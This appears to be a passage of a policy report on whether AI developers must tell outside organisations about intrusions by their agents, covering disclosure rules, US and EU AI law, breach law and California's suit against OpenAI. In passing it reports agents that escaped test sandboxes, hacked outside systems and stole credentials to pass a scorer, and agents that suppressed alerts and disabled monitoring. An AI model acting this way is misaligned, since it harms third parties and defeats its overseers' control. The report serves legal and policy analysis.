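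Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many more flaws than they have had the capacity to report. It also limits how many findings it sends to a single project without first agreeing on a pace with its maintainers. Some of the delay is therefore meant to help maintainers, since sending a volunteer hundreds of reports at once would not get the flaws fixed sooner.

OpenAI's review of old agent runs creates a similar backlog of third parties to notify, but there is less reason to space out those notices. Each owner usually has only one incident to deal with, and the notices don't all go to the same volunteer.

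### Why are the rules for flaws more exact?

The table compares the rules by what sets them off and how quickly the developer has to act.

| Situation | What leads to a message | Time limit for the first message | Time limit for publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer attacks an organisation (Anthropic, in GTG-1002) | An organisation is affected and Anthropic finds a notice "appropriate" | None stated | None stated |
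| Customer may hurt someone (OpenAI) | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | None stated | Safety report every six months, planned from early 2027 |
| Model finds a flaw (OpenAI) | OpenAI has validated the flaw | None | None; usually needs the maker's consent |
| Model finds a flaw (Anthropic) | Generally, a person has confirmed the flaw | "As soon as possible" | 30 or 45 days for reports from 2027; 90 days before |
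| Agent harms a third party (OpenAI) | OpenAI's notification criterion | None as reported | 6 or 12 business days, except for larger investigations |

Anthropic's rules on flaws are probably so detailed because software companies have been reporting flaws to one another for decades. The 90-day limit, the outside coordinators and the public catalogues in which makers list known flaws already existed. In an older page, *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic used this system as a template for how AI developers should warn each other about risks in their models.

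But OpenAI had the same decades of practice to draw on and chose to set no deadline. Developers still decide how firmly to commit themselves, even with that experience as a template. The practice is also not fully settled. Google and Microsoft argued in 2015 when Google published a flaw under a rigid 90-day policy, and Anthropic is now cutting the period for the most serious flaws by two thirds.

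Who bears the burden probably explains more. A publication deadline mainly pressures the maker to produce a fix in time. The finder gets the credit, and OpenAI's policy provides for crediting its security research team. A deadline for notices would pressure the developer to admit on a fixed schedule that its own model had broken into someone's system. OpenAI also broadened its criteria for police referrals within months, when it had little practice of its own, which suggests that long experience is not essential.

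For each flaw Anthropic has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the details that does not reveal them. When it later publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. This method would also suit notices to affected organisations. A developer could list incidents by hash without naming any victim, and an affected organisation could later check its notice against the list to confirm that the developer had a record of the case by the day the hash appeared.

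## Does any law require notice to the affected party?

The AI laws of California, New York and the European Union require developers to report certain incidents to a public authority, but none requires them to notify an organisation affected by their model. Data breach laws require notices to private parties, but mostly from whoever held the data. If an agent breaks into an organisation, the organisation may therefore have to notify its own customers even though the agent's developer has no duty to notify the organisation.

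### California and New York

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- **Tampering with weights.** Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
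- **Catastrophic harm.** A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

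A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of conduct, such as the model escaping its developer's control or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Even then, the law does not require the developer to warn the people in danger.

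Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. OpenAI reportedly spends more than that every two days on its review of old agent runs. The penalty applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no civil penalty if they fail to report.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same four kinds of incident. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this deadline is much shorter than California's. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and penalties rise to $3 million after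 a first violation. The Act creates no right for private parties, including affected organisations, to sue over violations such as a failure to report.

The 72 hours run from the developer's determination, so a developer that learns in 2027 of something its model did in 2026 might have to report it. This is uncertain because courts are often reluctant to apply a new law to past events. The answer could matter to OpenAI, whose review of old runs may continue into 2027.

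### The European Union

*Article 55* of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models on the European market. These providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

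The Act does not define undue delay in days. The code of practice that OpenAI has signed does so in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

| What the model led to | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
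| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

Each period starts when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonably likely suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. No developer has made commitments this specific to affected parties.

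### Where the reports go

A California incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, but it does not have to name the affected party. State officials may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not mention passing it to the affected party. The affected party also cannot obtain it through a public records request, because California exempts these reports. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymous, aggregated annual summaries, in which an affected organisation would probably not recognise itself. New York has similar rules, with annual summaries from 2028.

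The European code requires the first report to identify the victim or affected group, so the AI Office may know who was affected. But the code's incident-reporting commitment does not require the provider to tell that party. It does require signatories to help users and other third parties report serious incidents, by telling them about any direct channels for doing so.

Signatories also recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which gives a company one less reason to keep quiet. This assurance covers reports of serious incidents, but a developer's lawyers may worry more about a letter to a victim, who could use it in a lawsuit.

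An authority can learn of an incident before the victim does, as seems to have happened with one of the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to European Commission officials, OpenAI and Anthropic both told them about their incidents before the incidents became public. When Anthropic published its account, it was still trying to reach one of the affected organisations.

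Affected organisations also have few formal ways to make the AI Office act. Help Net Security explains that the public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers. A separate channel does, but only companies that build AI systems on a provider's model can use it. A hospital or wiki that an agent has damaged could normally use neither. Developers' employees can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool, which may be more useful to a victim that doesn't yet know what happened.

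In California, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident. This could help an organisation that has traced an intrusion to an AI developer, but most affected organisations would need notice from the developer to make that connection.

### How a serious incident can escape mandatory reporting

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that OpenAI may have had no duty under American state AI laws to report the Hugging Face breach. The paper, written for the Institute for Law and AI, covers California, New York and Illinois, whose SB 315 uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

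The categories for tampering with weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control all require a level of actual harm that the breach did not reach. The only remaining category is deception, which applies only if several conditions are all met.

The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen information. But they may also have just used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August account makes the case for deception somewhat stronger, because an agent that breaks into a company to keep the scorer from rejecting its answer is arguably trying to pass the test by deception, though learning how a scorer works is not in itself deceptive.

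The incident happened during an evaluation, but probably not one designed to elicit this behaviour. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company.

They consider the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no physical injury, far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the definition. This is a reasonable reading, but the deception category does not require any harm, and legislators presumably wanted it to cover some incidents that ended well. The agents also carried out a cyberattack that nobody had directed, which is the kind of conduct the definition of catastrophic risk describes. A regulator could argue that such an attack shows increased risk even if the victim recovers quickly.

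The developer first decides whether an incident is reportable, and there is enough room for argument that it could decide in good faith not to report it. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law is circular here, because officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has increased, without the information a report is meant to provide.

They would lower the threshold for brief reports and extend reporting to unexpected behaviour, security failures and signs of dangerous capabilities, even when nobody has been harmed. They also want more information about unreleased models and want regulators to have the power to demand details. One question they want answered is how quickly OpenAI alerted affected parties.

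They do not propose that the law require developers to alert affected parties. They would allow governments to pass information on to vulnerable companies, but some of their other proposals would make this difficult. They suggest that reporting deadlines could be more relaxed for events like the Hugging Face breach, and that companies could anonymise and aggregate some reports. That may suit a regulator that wants to understand how models behave, but a company whose passwords have been stolen needs to know quickly, and an authority cannot warn it if the report does not identify it.

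### Which incidents count in Europe?

The European threshold is lower than the American one but also unclear. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists the Act's criteria for a serious incident, which do not include cyberattacks: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

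The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but it uses the Act's definition of any term the Act defines. A provider could therefore argue that a break-in is reportable only if it also caused one of the harms listed in the Act. The AI Office could reply that the code is plainly meant to make cyberattacks reportable, and that stealing a database harms property or infringes data protection rights. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it concerns a separate duty for high-risk AI systems and does not address Article 55.

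It is also unclear how far the duty covers unreleased models. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. But the European Commission's *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage of the Act, describes a duty to report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. The two are compatible if the duty covers continued development of a model already on the market but not a model used only for research.

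The code treats versions of a model with different safeguards as the same model. Whether OpenAI has to report an incident could therefore depend on whether its experimental model is a new model or a variant of one it already sells, and outsiders usually can't tell which it is.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, took part in that attack. The Act would be harder to apply if a research model alone had carried out the same attack.

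OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about the German wiki but would not say when it arrived. Outside investigators had attributed 14,666 edits across 4,584 of the wiki's pages to 3,103 agents.

By contrast, a Commission spokesperson told the news outlet Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no official report on the RubyGems intrusion, although the company was in contact with the AI Office about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. An intrusion into a service that distributes software would normally seem more serious than messages on a dormant wiki. OpenAI may have concluded that its agents did little damage at RubyGems, or it may have reported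 the wiki messages because of the publicity.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about model safety and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself. By mid-October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), and lawyers were disputing whether the Act covered the break-ins. Any fine for breaching the reporting duty would be for failing to inform the authorities, rather than the affected organisation.

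### Breach laws bind whoever held the data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, places most breach duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. American states and Australia have comparable laws. Critical infrastructure operators and listed companies have further duties, which can apply even if no personal data is involved.

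| Law | Who must tell whom | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Controller tells the data protection authority | Personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Controller tells the people concerned | Breach likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay | Same as Article 33 |
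| California's breach law | Business that owns or licenses the data tells California residents, and the Attorney General if more than 500 are affected | An unauthorised person acquires certain unencrypted personal information | 30 days after discovery for residents | Injured customers can sue for damages |
| Australia's notifiable data breach scheme | Agency or business holding the data tells the Information Commissioner and the people at risk | Unauthorised access, disclosure or loss likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable, after up to 30 days to assess a suspected breach | A$50 million or more for a company in serious cases |
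| EU's NIS2 directive | Operators of essential and important services tell a national authority and, where appropriate, their users | Significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover for essential services |
| US critical-infrastructure reporting act of 2022 | Covered operators tell the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | Substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect | Subpoena, then court enforcement |
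| US securities rules | Listed company tells investors | Material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after finding it material | Enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission |

Every American state, not only California, has its own breach law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches from 72 hours to 96 and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

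These laws generally require the organisation holding the data to warn people, on the assumption that it is best placed to do so. This makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, who won't warn anyone. An AI developer whose agent has broken in could easily send a warning, but the law treats the developer as the intruder and leaves the duty with the organisation holding the data.

If an agent copied a small European company's customer list, with names, home addresses and bank details, the company would probably have to report the breach to its data protection authority and perhaps write to every customer. But the 72-hour reporting period starts only when the company becomes aware of the breach. If the developer doesn't tell the company and the company doesn't notice the breach itself, the customers may never hear of it. The company may not have broken the notification rules, though it could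 still be liable for poor security.

A developer's notice can start the recipient's legal deadlines. Guidance from the European Data Protection Board treats a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A message saying only that a model behaved unexpectedly on the recipient's website might not provide that certainty, but the recipient would have to investigate. A notice that lists the files the agent opened could save the recipient much of this work, but it could also start the 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach.

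Some breach rules require one organisation to tell another. Under the GDPR, a processor, such as a payroll firm handling data for a client, must tell the client about a breach without undue delay. California has a similar rule for a business that maintains personal information it doesn't own. If an agent broke into a cloud company that stored a client's customer records, such rules would require the cloud company to tell the client. They were not written for the agent's developer, which had no agreement to look after the data.

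Critical-infrastructure rules likewise depend mainly on whose service was affected. Under NIS2, considerable damage to other people is a factor in whether an incident is significant, so if NIS2 applied to an AI developer's own service, harm to outsiders could help make an incident reportable. But the mandatory report would go to a national authority, with a warning to the service's users where appropriate.

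### When the developer keeps a copy

A developer's legal position may change if its agent brings personal data back to the developer's systems. In one of Anthropic's July cases, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a company's user data in bulk. Such data can end up in the transcripts and logs a developer stores, so the developer may then hold personal data about people it has never dealt with.

Under the GDPR, the answer depends on whether the developer has become a controller. It could argue that it never decided to collect the data, because the agent acted against the developer's intentions. That argument is much weaker once staff have found the data and chosen to keep it, for example as evidence, because the developer has then decided why to store it and for how long. The GDPR also has to apply to the developer's activity, which is uncertain when an American developer runs a test in America.

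Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned must normally inform that person within a month and say where the data came from. There are exceptions, including one for disproportionate effort, which a developer might invoke if it had only a list of usernames. If the duty applies, a customer could learn from the developer that their data came from a particular company, and that company might then hear about the break-in from the customer.

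Duties to report a data breach could arise if the developer's copy leaked. In California, a business that maintains personal information it does not own must notify the owner immediately after discovering that an unauthorised person has acquired it. Suppose that an agent takes a customer database from a company, the developer stores it in its logs, and another agent posts it on a public website where strangers download it. The developer might then have to notify the company of the leak, even if it did not have to notify the company that the first agent had taken the data. The law's wording seems to cover this case, although legislators probably had hosting companies and other service providers in mind.

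The developer can reduce these risks by deleting the copy, but the copy may be the best evidence of what the agent took. If the developer deletes it before contacting the affected organisation, the organisation may have to assume that the agent took every record and warn everyone in its database. It would be safer to restrict access to the copy, tell the organisation, and delete the copy once the organisation has what it needs.

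OpenAI is more clearly responsible for the 53 user-provided images that its agents posted to image-hosting sites. It already held these images, so it was probably the controller of any personal data in them. If an image showed an identifiable person protected by the GDPR, posting it without permission could be a personal data breach by OpenAI. OpenAI would then have had to report the breach to a regulator unless it was unlikely to put people at risk, and to tell the person if the risk was high. A photograph of somebody's medical records, for example, could easily create such a duty.

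### Hugging Face and Medicare, duty by duty

The table applies these duties to the best-documented incidents. "Clear" means the known facts meet the conditions that trigger the duty, "arguable" means they might, and "not met" means they do not or the law does not apply. These assessments rely on public information, and facts known only to OpenAI or the affected organisation could change them.

| Duty | Who would tell whom | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
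|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control | OpenAI tells California's Office of Emergency Services | Not met: no injury or catastrophic damage | Not met: no injury or catastrophic damage |
| SB 53: deception | OpenAI tells the same office | Arguable, but the catastrophic-risk condition is hard to meet | Not met: no known deception of OpenAI |
| SB 53: 24-hour warning | OpenAI tells the police or another authority | Not met: no imminent physical danger | Not met: no imminent physical danger |
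| RAISE Act | OpenAI tells New York's Department of Financial Services | Not met: not yet in force | Not met: not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | OpenAI tells the AI Office | Arguable; Herbosch considers it reportable | Arguable: unreleased model and harm outside the EU |
| EU code, five-day deadline | OpenAI tells the AI Office | Clear on the wording of the deadline, which names cyberattacks | Arguable: depends on the model and the seriousness of the breach |
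| GDPR, Article 33 | Affected organisation tells a data protection authority | Arguable: records about search queries might identify people | Not met: no known personal data or EU connection |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Affected organisation tells the people concerned | Not met: no known high risk to them | Not met: no known personal data |
| California's breach law | Affected organisation tells residents | Not met: no known loss of the listed kinds of data | Not met: no known personal data |
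| Australia's data breach scheme | Affected organisation tells the Commissioner and people at risk | Not met: no known likelihood of serious harm to individuals | Not met: no evidence of access to personal records |
| Critical-infrastructure rules | Affected organisation tells a cybersecurity authority | Arguable: depends on whether NIS2 covers its services | Not met: the portal mainly publishes statistics |
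| US securities rules | Affected organisation tells investors | Not met: not a listed company | Not met: a government agency |
| GDPR, Article 14 | OpenAI tells people whose data it copied | Arguable: depends on whether it kept data that identifies anyone | Not met: no known personal data |

Seven of these duties require OpenAI to give notice, but none of the seven requires notice to Hugging Face or Services Australia. OpenAI was therefore not fulfilling a duty under any of these laws when it told them what had happened.

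A developer can meet the European code's deadline for reporting to an authority without telling the victim. OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, so if the code applied, the AI Office should have received a report by 17 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, more than three weeks after that deadline.

Whether any law required notice in the Medicare case also depends on what the agent retrieved, and OpenAI's account of that changed. If the credentials OpenAI eventually listed had given access to a database of patients, Services Australia might have had to notify those patients. The agency would have needed accurate information from OpenAI to know it had that duty.

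### How the law could come to require a notice

On 9 October, the Trump administration said it was requiring AI companies to notify affected parties. This comes closest to a legal duty to notify, but an official's statement does not create such a duty by itself. The duty would normally need a basis in a statute, a regulation, a binding order or a contract with the company. Without one, a developer that ignored the requirement might anger the government but face no legal penalty.

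New York's new office could try to require notices to affected organisations without a new law. The New York State Senate text lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. A developer might object that this power covers only reports to the state and public statements, not private letters.

California has less flexibility. Its Department of Technology has to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Lowering the threshold for incidents or adding a duty to tell victims would need new legislation.

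In Europe, the experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter have recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. Notifying victims would take providers little extra work, because they already have to identify the victim and describe the harm in their reports. But Article 55 requires reports only to authorities. Unless legislators changed the Act, a promise in the code to notify victims would go beyond the law, and the AI Office might struggle to fine a provider for breaking it.

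## Can a developer be held to a voluntary promise?

No current law is known to require OpenAI to tell an affected organisation what OpenAI's agents did, so it matters whether anyone can enforce the company's promise to do so. Consumer-protection law, contracts and negligence law can give a published promise some force. Public-nuisance law can make a company liable even if it promised nothing. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public and created a public nuisance. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

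### Deceptive statements

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, as Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) explains. A practice can count as fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public, even if nobody intended to cheat. The Attorney General can sue without a victim's complaint. A private person can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice, and in a case about a misleading statement they usually have to show that they relied on it. OpenAI published its promise months after its agents arrived at the German wiki, so the wiki's owner could hardly have relied on it.

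A broken promise is not automatically deceptive, because the company may have meant to keep it. Regulators have a better case if the company never intended to keep it, or claimed to be doing something that it was not doing. OpenAI's rule on notices describes the company as currently identifying and notifying third parties, which would be misleading if it had stopped. But a regulator could hardly use the rule to prove that a particular notice was late, since "on a rolling basis" sets no deadline.

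A company's later claims about what it has done may be easier for a regulator to challenge than its original promise. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri, replying to the lawsuit, said the steps the company had taken included notifying affected organisations. As reported, he did not limit this to the organisations OpenAI had identified so far. If OpenAI knew when he said this that it had not contacted a badly affected organisation, a regulator could challenge his statement on that basis.

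In May 2026 California sued the genetic-testing company formerly called 23andMe over a 2023 data breach and the company's statements about it. The state alleges that 23andMe told customers there had been no security incident within its systems while it was negotiating a ransom with the intruder. The allegation appears in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $4.6 Million Settlement, Consumer Relief with Mortgage Servicer* (2026), a page of several announcements. A developer might face a similar claim if it publicly played down an intrusion and left out stolen credentials it knew about. OpenAI's first account of the Medicare break-in was wrong or incomplete about credentials, but it is not publicly known whether OpenAI realised this at the time.

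### Contracts, negligence and public nuisance

A contract can give the clearest right to a notice, because the parties can agree on when it is due, who receives it and what it must contain. A business customer can negotiate a term that requires the developer to report security incidents affecting the customer's data, and can sue if the developer fails to report one.

Affected strangers normally have no such contract. They could argue that OpenAI's published promise is a contract with them, but a contract usually requires each side to give something in exchange, and they have given nothing. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if somebody reasonably relied on it. An organisation might have to show, for example, that it did no monitoring of its own because it expected OpenAI to warn it, and few judges would find that reasonable.

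A regulator can also negotiate a binding promise. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes an agreement that Bonta signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The article does not mention a requirement to notify affected third parties, but a future agreement could include one. The state could then enforce it without proving that OpenAI had deceived anyone.

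Someone who suffers harm can sue a company for negligence, even if it made no promise, when it owed them reasonable care and failed to take it. A developer whose agent has published a stranger's password has created a danger, and courts sometimes require whoever created a danger to warn the people it threatens. In a suit against OpenAI, the plaintiff could use the company's notification criterion as evidence that it considered a notice a reasonable precaution.

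A plaintiff can also claim negligent undertaking, meaning that a company voluntarily took on a protective task and did it carelessly. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes this claim, along with negligent failure to warn. Lines sued OpenAI and Sam Altman before the Hugging Face attack, so his case does not concern it. But the same argument could apply to OpenAI's review of old runs, because OpenAI has undertaken to find and warn affected parties. However, the traditional rule covers physical harm, and the plaintiff usually has to show that the carelessness increased the danger or that somebody relied on the company.

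Most organisations affected so far seem to have lost staff time, data or money. California courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers because of a leak at a nearby gas storage site but had suffered no injury or property damage. An organisation suing over a late notice would also have to separate the harm caused by the delay from the harm caused by the intrusion. Services Australia, for example, would have to show what it lost because OpenAI waited at least 29 days to write to it.

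A public nuisance is an interference with rights that a community or a considerable number of people share, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. Public officials bring most of these cases. In California, a private party can sue only if the nuisance has injured it in a special way. It is uncertain how well the idea fits risky computer experiments.

| Route | Who can use it | What they have to show | Main difficulty for an affected stranger |
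|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission; in California, also people who lost money or property | Deceptive, unfair or unlawful conduct | Probably did not rely on the promise |
| Contract | The parties to it, mainly customers | A term on notices and a breach of that term | Has no contract |
| Negligence | Anyone harmed | Lack of reasonable care that caused the harm | Courts often refuse damages for purely financial losses |
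| Public nuisance | Mainly public officials | Unreasonable interference with shared rights | Needs a special injury to sue |

### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, filed the suit in San Francisco Superior Court. It is the first suit by a state over the agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

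The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured its customers and the public that it tested models in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring, while failing to follow its internal policies and missing signs that agents had escaped. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Attorney General Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The promises at issue therefore concern preventing incidents, not telling the people affected by them.

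The state's other claim, public nuisance, does not rely on anything OpenAI promised. The state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

The state's account differs from OpenAI's in one respect. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, an alert from its own monitoring led it to the agents.

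Xinhua reports that the state alleges OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported the incidents itself, and that the figure is not a count of separately confirmed cyberattacks.

Even if both numbers are right, the difference of more than 53 does not mean that more than 53 victims were not told. Some incidents may have stayed inside OpenAI's own systems, and in others OpenAI may have written to the owner privately. By late September it had notified over 100 organisations, more than the number of incidents in the complaint. One incident can affect several organisations, and OpenAI may not count minor cases such as agent spam as a loss of control.

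The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on 30 September, 47 days before it sued, and alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state as saying that it instead received some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. Those communications may include notices to affected organisations. If so, the state has some evidence of what OpenAI told them, though the redactions may make it hard to judge whether the notices were complete.

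In the opening pages of the complaint, the state summarises its case and criticises a lack of transparency towards the public and regulators. It does not accuse OpenAI there of failing to notify an affected organisation or of notifying one too late. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) likewise summarises the case as one about safeguards, monitoring and misleading the public. Press accounts of the claims do not mention late or missing notices either.

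OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Pusateri also pointed to the company's technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. He does not address the figures of 80 and 27 in the published versions of his statement. He is right that other developers' agents have broken into outside systems, but this would not excuse OpenAI if it had misled the public about its own testing.

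### What the state could win

The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500).

A court could reach a very different number. It might find that many of the incidents broke no law, or that only one of the defendants was responsible. It could also count misleading statements, or the people who received them, instead of incidents. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial court counted individual communications. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 Californians, to take an arbitrary number, and counted one violation per person for each defendant, the maximum would be $500 million.

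An injunction could still affect OpenAI's conduct more than a fine would. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and end the nuisance, and a judge could require stronger isolation or closer monitoring. In principle, the judge could also order OpenAI to notify affected organisations within a fixed time. OpenAI would then risk further penalties for a late notice, even if its voluntary criterion allowed the delay. Press accounts of the state's requested remedies do not mention such a deadline.

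Injunctions can also take effect long before a case ends. California sued the property company MV Realty in December 2023, and in September 2024 it obtained a preliminary injunction that required the company to end its claims on people's homes. The case settled in May 2026, when the company agreed to pay about $1.3 million in restitution and $1.2 million in penalties.

The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. The amount could far exceed $400,000 because it depends on OpenAI's earnings. But the state would have to connect those profits to the alleged conduct, which is difficult for an experimental model that OpenAI never sold. The state might have more success with products whose buyers had relied on OpenAI's safety assurances.

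Affected organisations may receive little of this money. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, writes that the state wants monetary damages, but the title of the complaint refers to civil penalties and equitable relief. Civil penalties go to public funds. Restitution would return money or property that OpenAI gained through the alleged practices, so it would probably not cover a company's bill for cleaning up its servers. The company would have to bring its own case to recover that cost.

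Other states could add to the pressure. Several attorneys general have said they are investigating breaches linked to OpenAI's models. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, announces a joint demand for more openness. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June over the safety of ChatGPT, alleging deceptive practices, negligence and nuisance. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) gives the maximum penalty in Florida as $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure.

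### The FTC inquiry and the White House Accord

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek penalties if the company violates that order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled by accepting an order without a fine. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations of that order. The FTC could treat an AI developer's broken promise to notify third parties the same way, if it could show that the promise had misled consumers.

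On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026). It therefore probably did not start with how OpenAI treated the victims. The FTC may have since asked about notices to third parties, but it is not publicly known to have done so.

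On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. None of its reported terms deals with notifying affected organisations.

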